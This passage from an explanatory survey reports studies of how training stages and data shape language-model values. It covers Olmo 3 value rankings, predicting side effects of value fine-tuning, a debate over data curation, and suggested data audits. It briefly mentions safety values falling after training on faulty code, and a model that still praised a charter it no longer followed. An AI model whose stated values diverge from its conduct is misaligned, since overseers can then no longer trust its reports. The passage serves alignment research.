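Researchers can follow values through the later stages of training in Olmo 3 because its developers have released its data and intermediate versions. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage with 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged how far each reply favoured either value, and the researchers combined these judgments into a ranking of the values.

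Values related to safety, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose when the developers fine-tuned the model on example replies. They then fell during preference training, although the developers had curated that data too. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little, and safety had little priority in the finished model.

Part of this result may reflect refusals more than values. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the replies that count as most favourable often refuse the request, so a model that refuses more seems to hold the value more strongly. When the researchers wrote a new test without refusals, safety-related values still tended to move together, though less closely.

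Two of their other experiments show why labels on data can mislead. In one, they trained Olmo on pairs of replies from a well-known harmlessness dataset. The model became less safe, even though the preferred reply in each pair was the safer one. Many of the preferred replies were still worse than what Olmo would have written on its own. In the other, they trained Olmo on faulty computer code, and some safety-related values fell. Comparing the texts' embeddings couldn't predict this, because the requests looked like ordinary programming. The model's hidden states predicted it better.

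But curating data by its measured effect also worked. Fine-tuning Olmo on only the "safer" half of a set of real conversations made it safer than fine-tuning it on the whole set.

### Predicting what else will change

In the warmth experiment described earlier, training a model to be warmer also made it get more facts wrong, which a developer might not expect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict such side effects before training.

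They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, and fine-tuned four base models separately on each of 49 of them. They then tested each model on scenarios in which two values conflict. If a model acts on a value in a share a of its scenarios before training and a′ afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) for a rise, and (a′ − a) / a for a fall.

Suppose a model that acts on honesty 60% of the time is trained on kindness. If its honesty rate rises to 80%, the score is 0.5, because the rate has moved half of the way from 60% to 100%. If the rate falls to 30%, the score is −0.5, because the model has lost half of its original rate.

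Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (rank correlation 0.05). The best predictions came from the model's internal activity as it read replies that follow a value and replies that go against it. They reached a correlation of 0.45, out of a maximum of about 0.89 for this kind of method.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on 64 random sets of six values. Models kept to their values better under pressure when the values in the set had similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions had no clear effect. A developer could therefore compare internal representations to spot a set of values that seems coherent from its descriptions but that a model would have trouble keeping to.

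### Is curation good enough?

Supporters of curation can argue that a developer only needs to make a few important attitudes much more likely, and Tice's results suggest that a modest amount of added text can do that. Because the text works when it comes late in training, the developer can try several versions without repeating pretraining. The developer can leave less important attitudes to post-training and use tests to catch any remaining problems.

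A sceptic would reply that the best results come when documents openly demonstrate the wanted behaviour and the test resembles those documents. An attitude to dogs, or to their owners, doesn't come from such documents. It could build up from millions of remarks that no one would think of as statements of value, and a developer who hasn't noticed the attitude can't add text to correct it. Tests might miss it too, since Baines's model still produced praise for a charter it no longer followed.

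Sceptics have the better argument about whether choosing emotional reports by content controls a model's values, partly because nobody has shown that such reports in pretraining produce strong attitudes in a finished assistant. Nobody therefore knows how much influence there is to control. For attitudes a developer can name in advance, adding examples looks more promising than deleting words, provided that later training doesn't contradict the examples.

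### What an audit would check

Audits of training data usually start with topics and forbidden words. Wu and colleagues recommend that developers also check first-person data for the beliefs it expresses. For a set of conversations about dogs, developers would ask what kind of person would react the way each speaker does, and whether the same kind of person appears repeatedly.

The auditor would also need to know who is speaking. A frightened remark in the Assistant's own replies probably matters more than the same remark from a user or in a worksheet, given how much the format changed the results for first-person reactions. If a language model wrote the data, the auditor should find out which one and whether it shares a starting point with the model in training.

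Stance needs to be checked separately from topic, because a confident claim and a hedged one can be about the same thing. The request before each reply also needs checking, because it determined whether insecure code taught harmful or harmless lessons. The Olmo experiment suggests comparing each reply with what the model would have written without training, because a reply that is kind to dogs by ordinary standards could still make the model less kind than it was.

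The auditor should then test the trained model on tasks that the data never mentioned. A quiz, for example, was one of the best ways to detect the belief that one is incapable. To test attitudes to dogs, the auditor might have the model plan a park, divide a charity's budget or choose between two otherwise equally good flats, one of which allows pets. The tests should include real decisions as well as questions about values, and the auditor should repeat them after every later stage of training.

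Auditors can't test everything a model might do, but Liu's method could help them decide where to start. They could rank values by how close the model's internal representations of them are to its representations of the values in the training data, then test the closest first.
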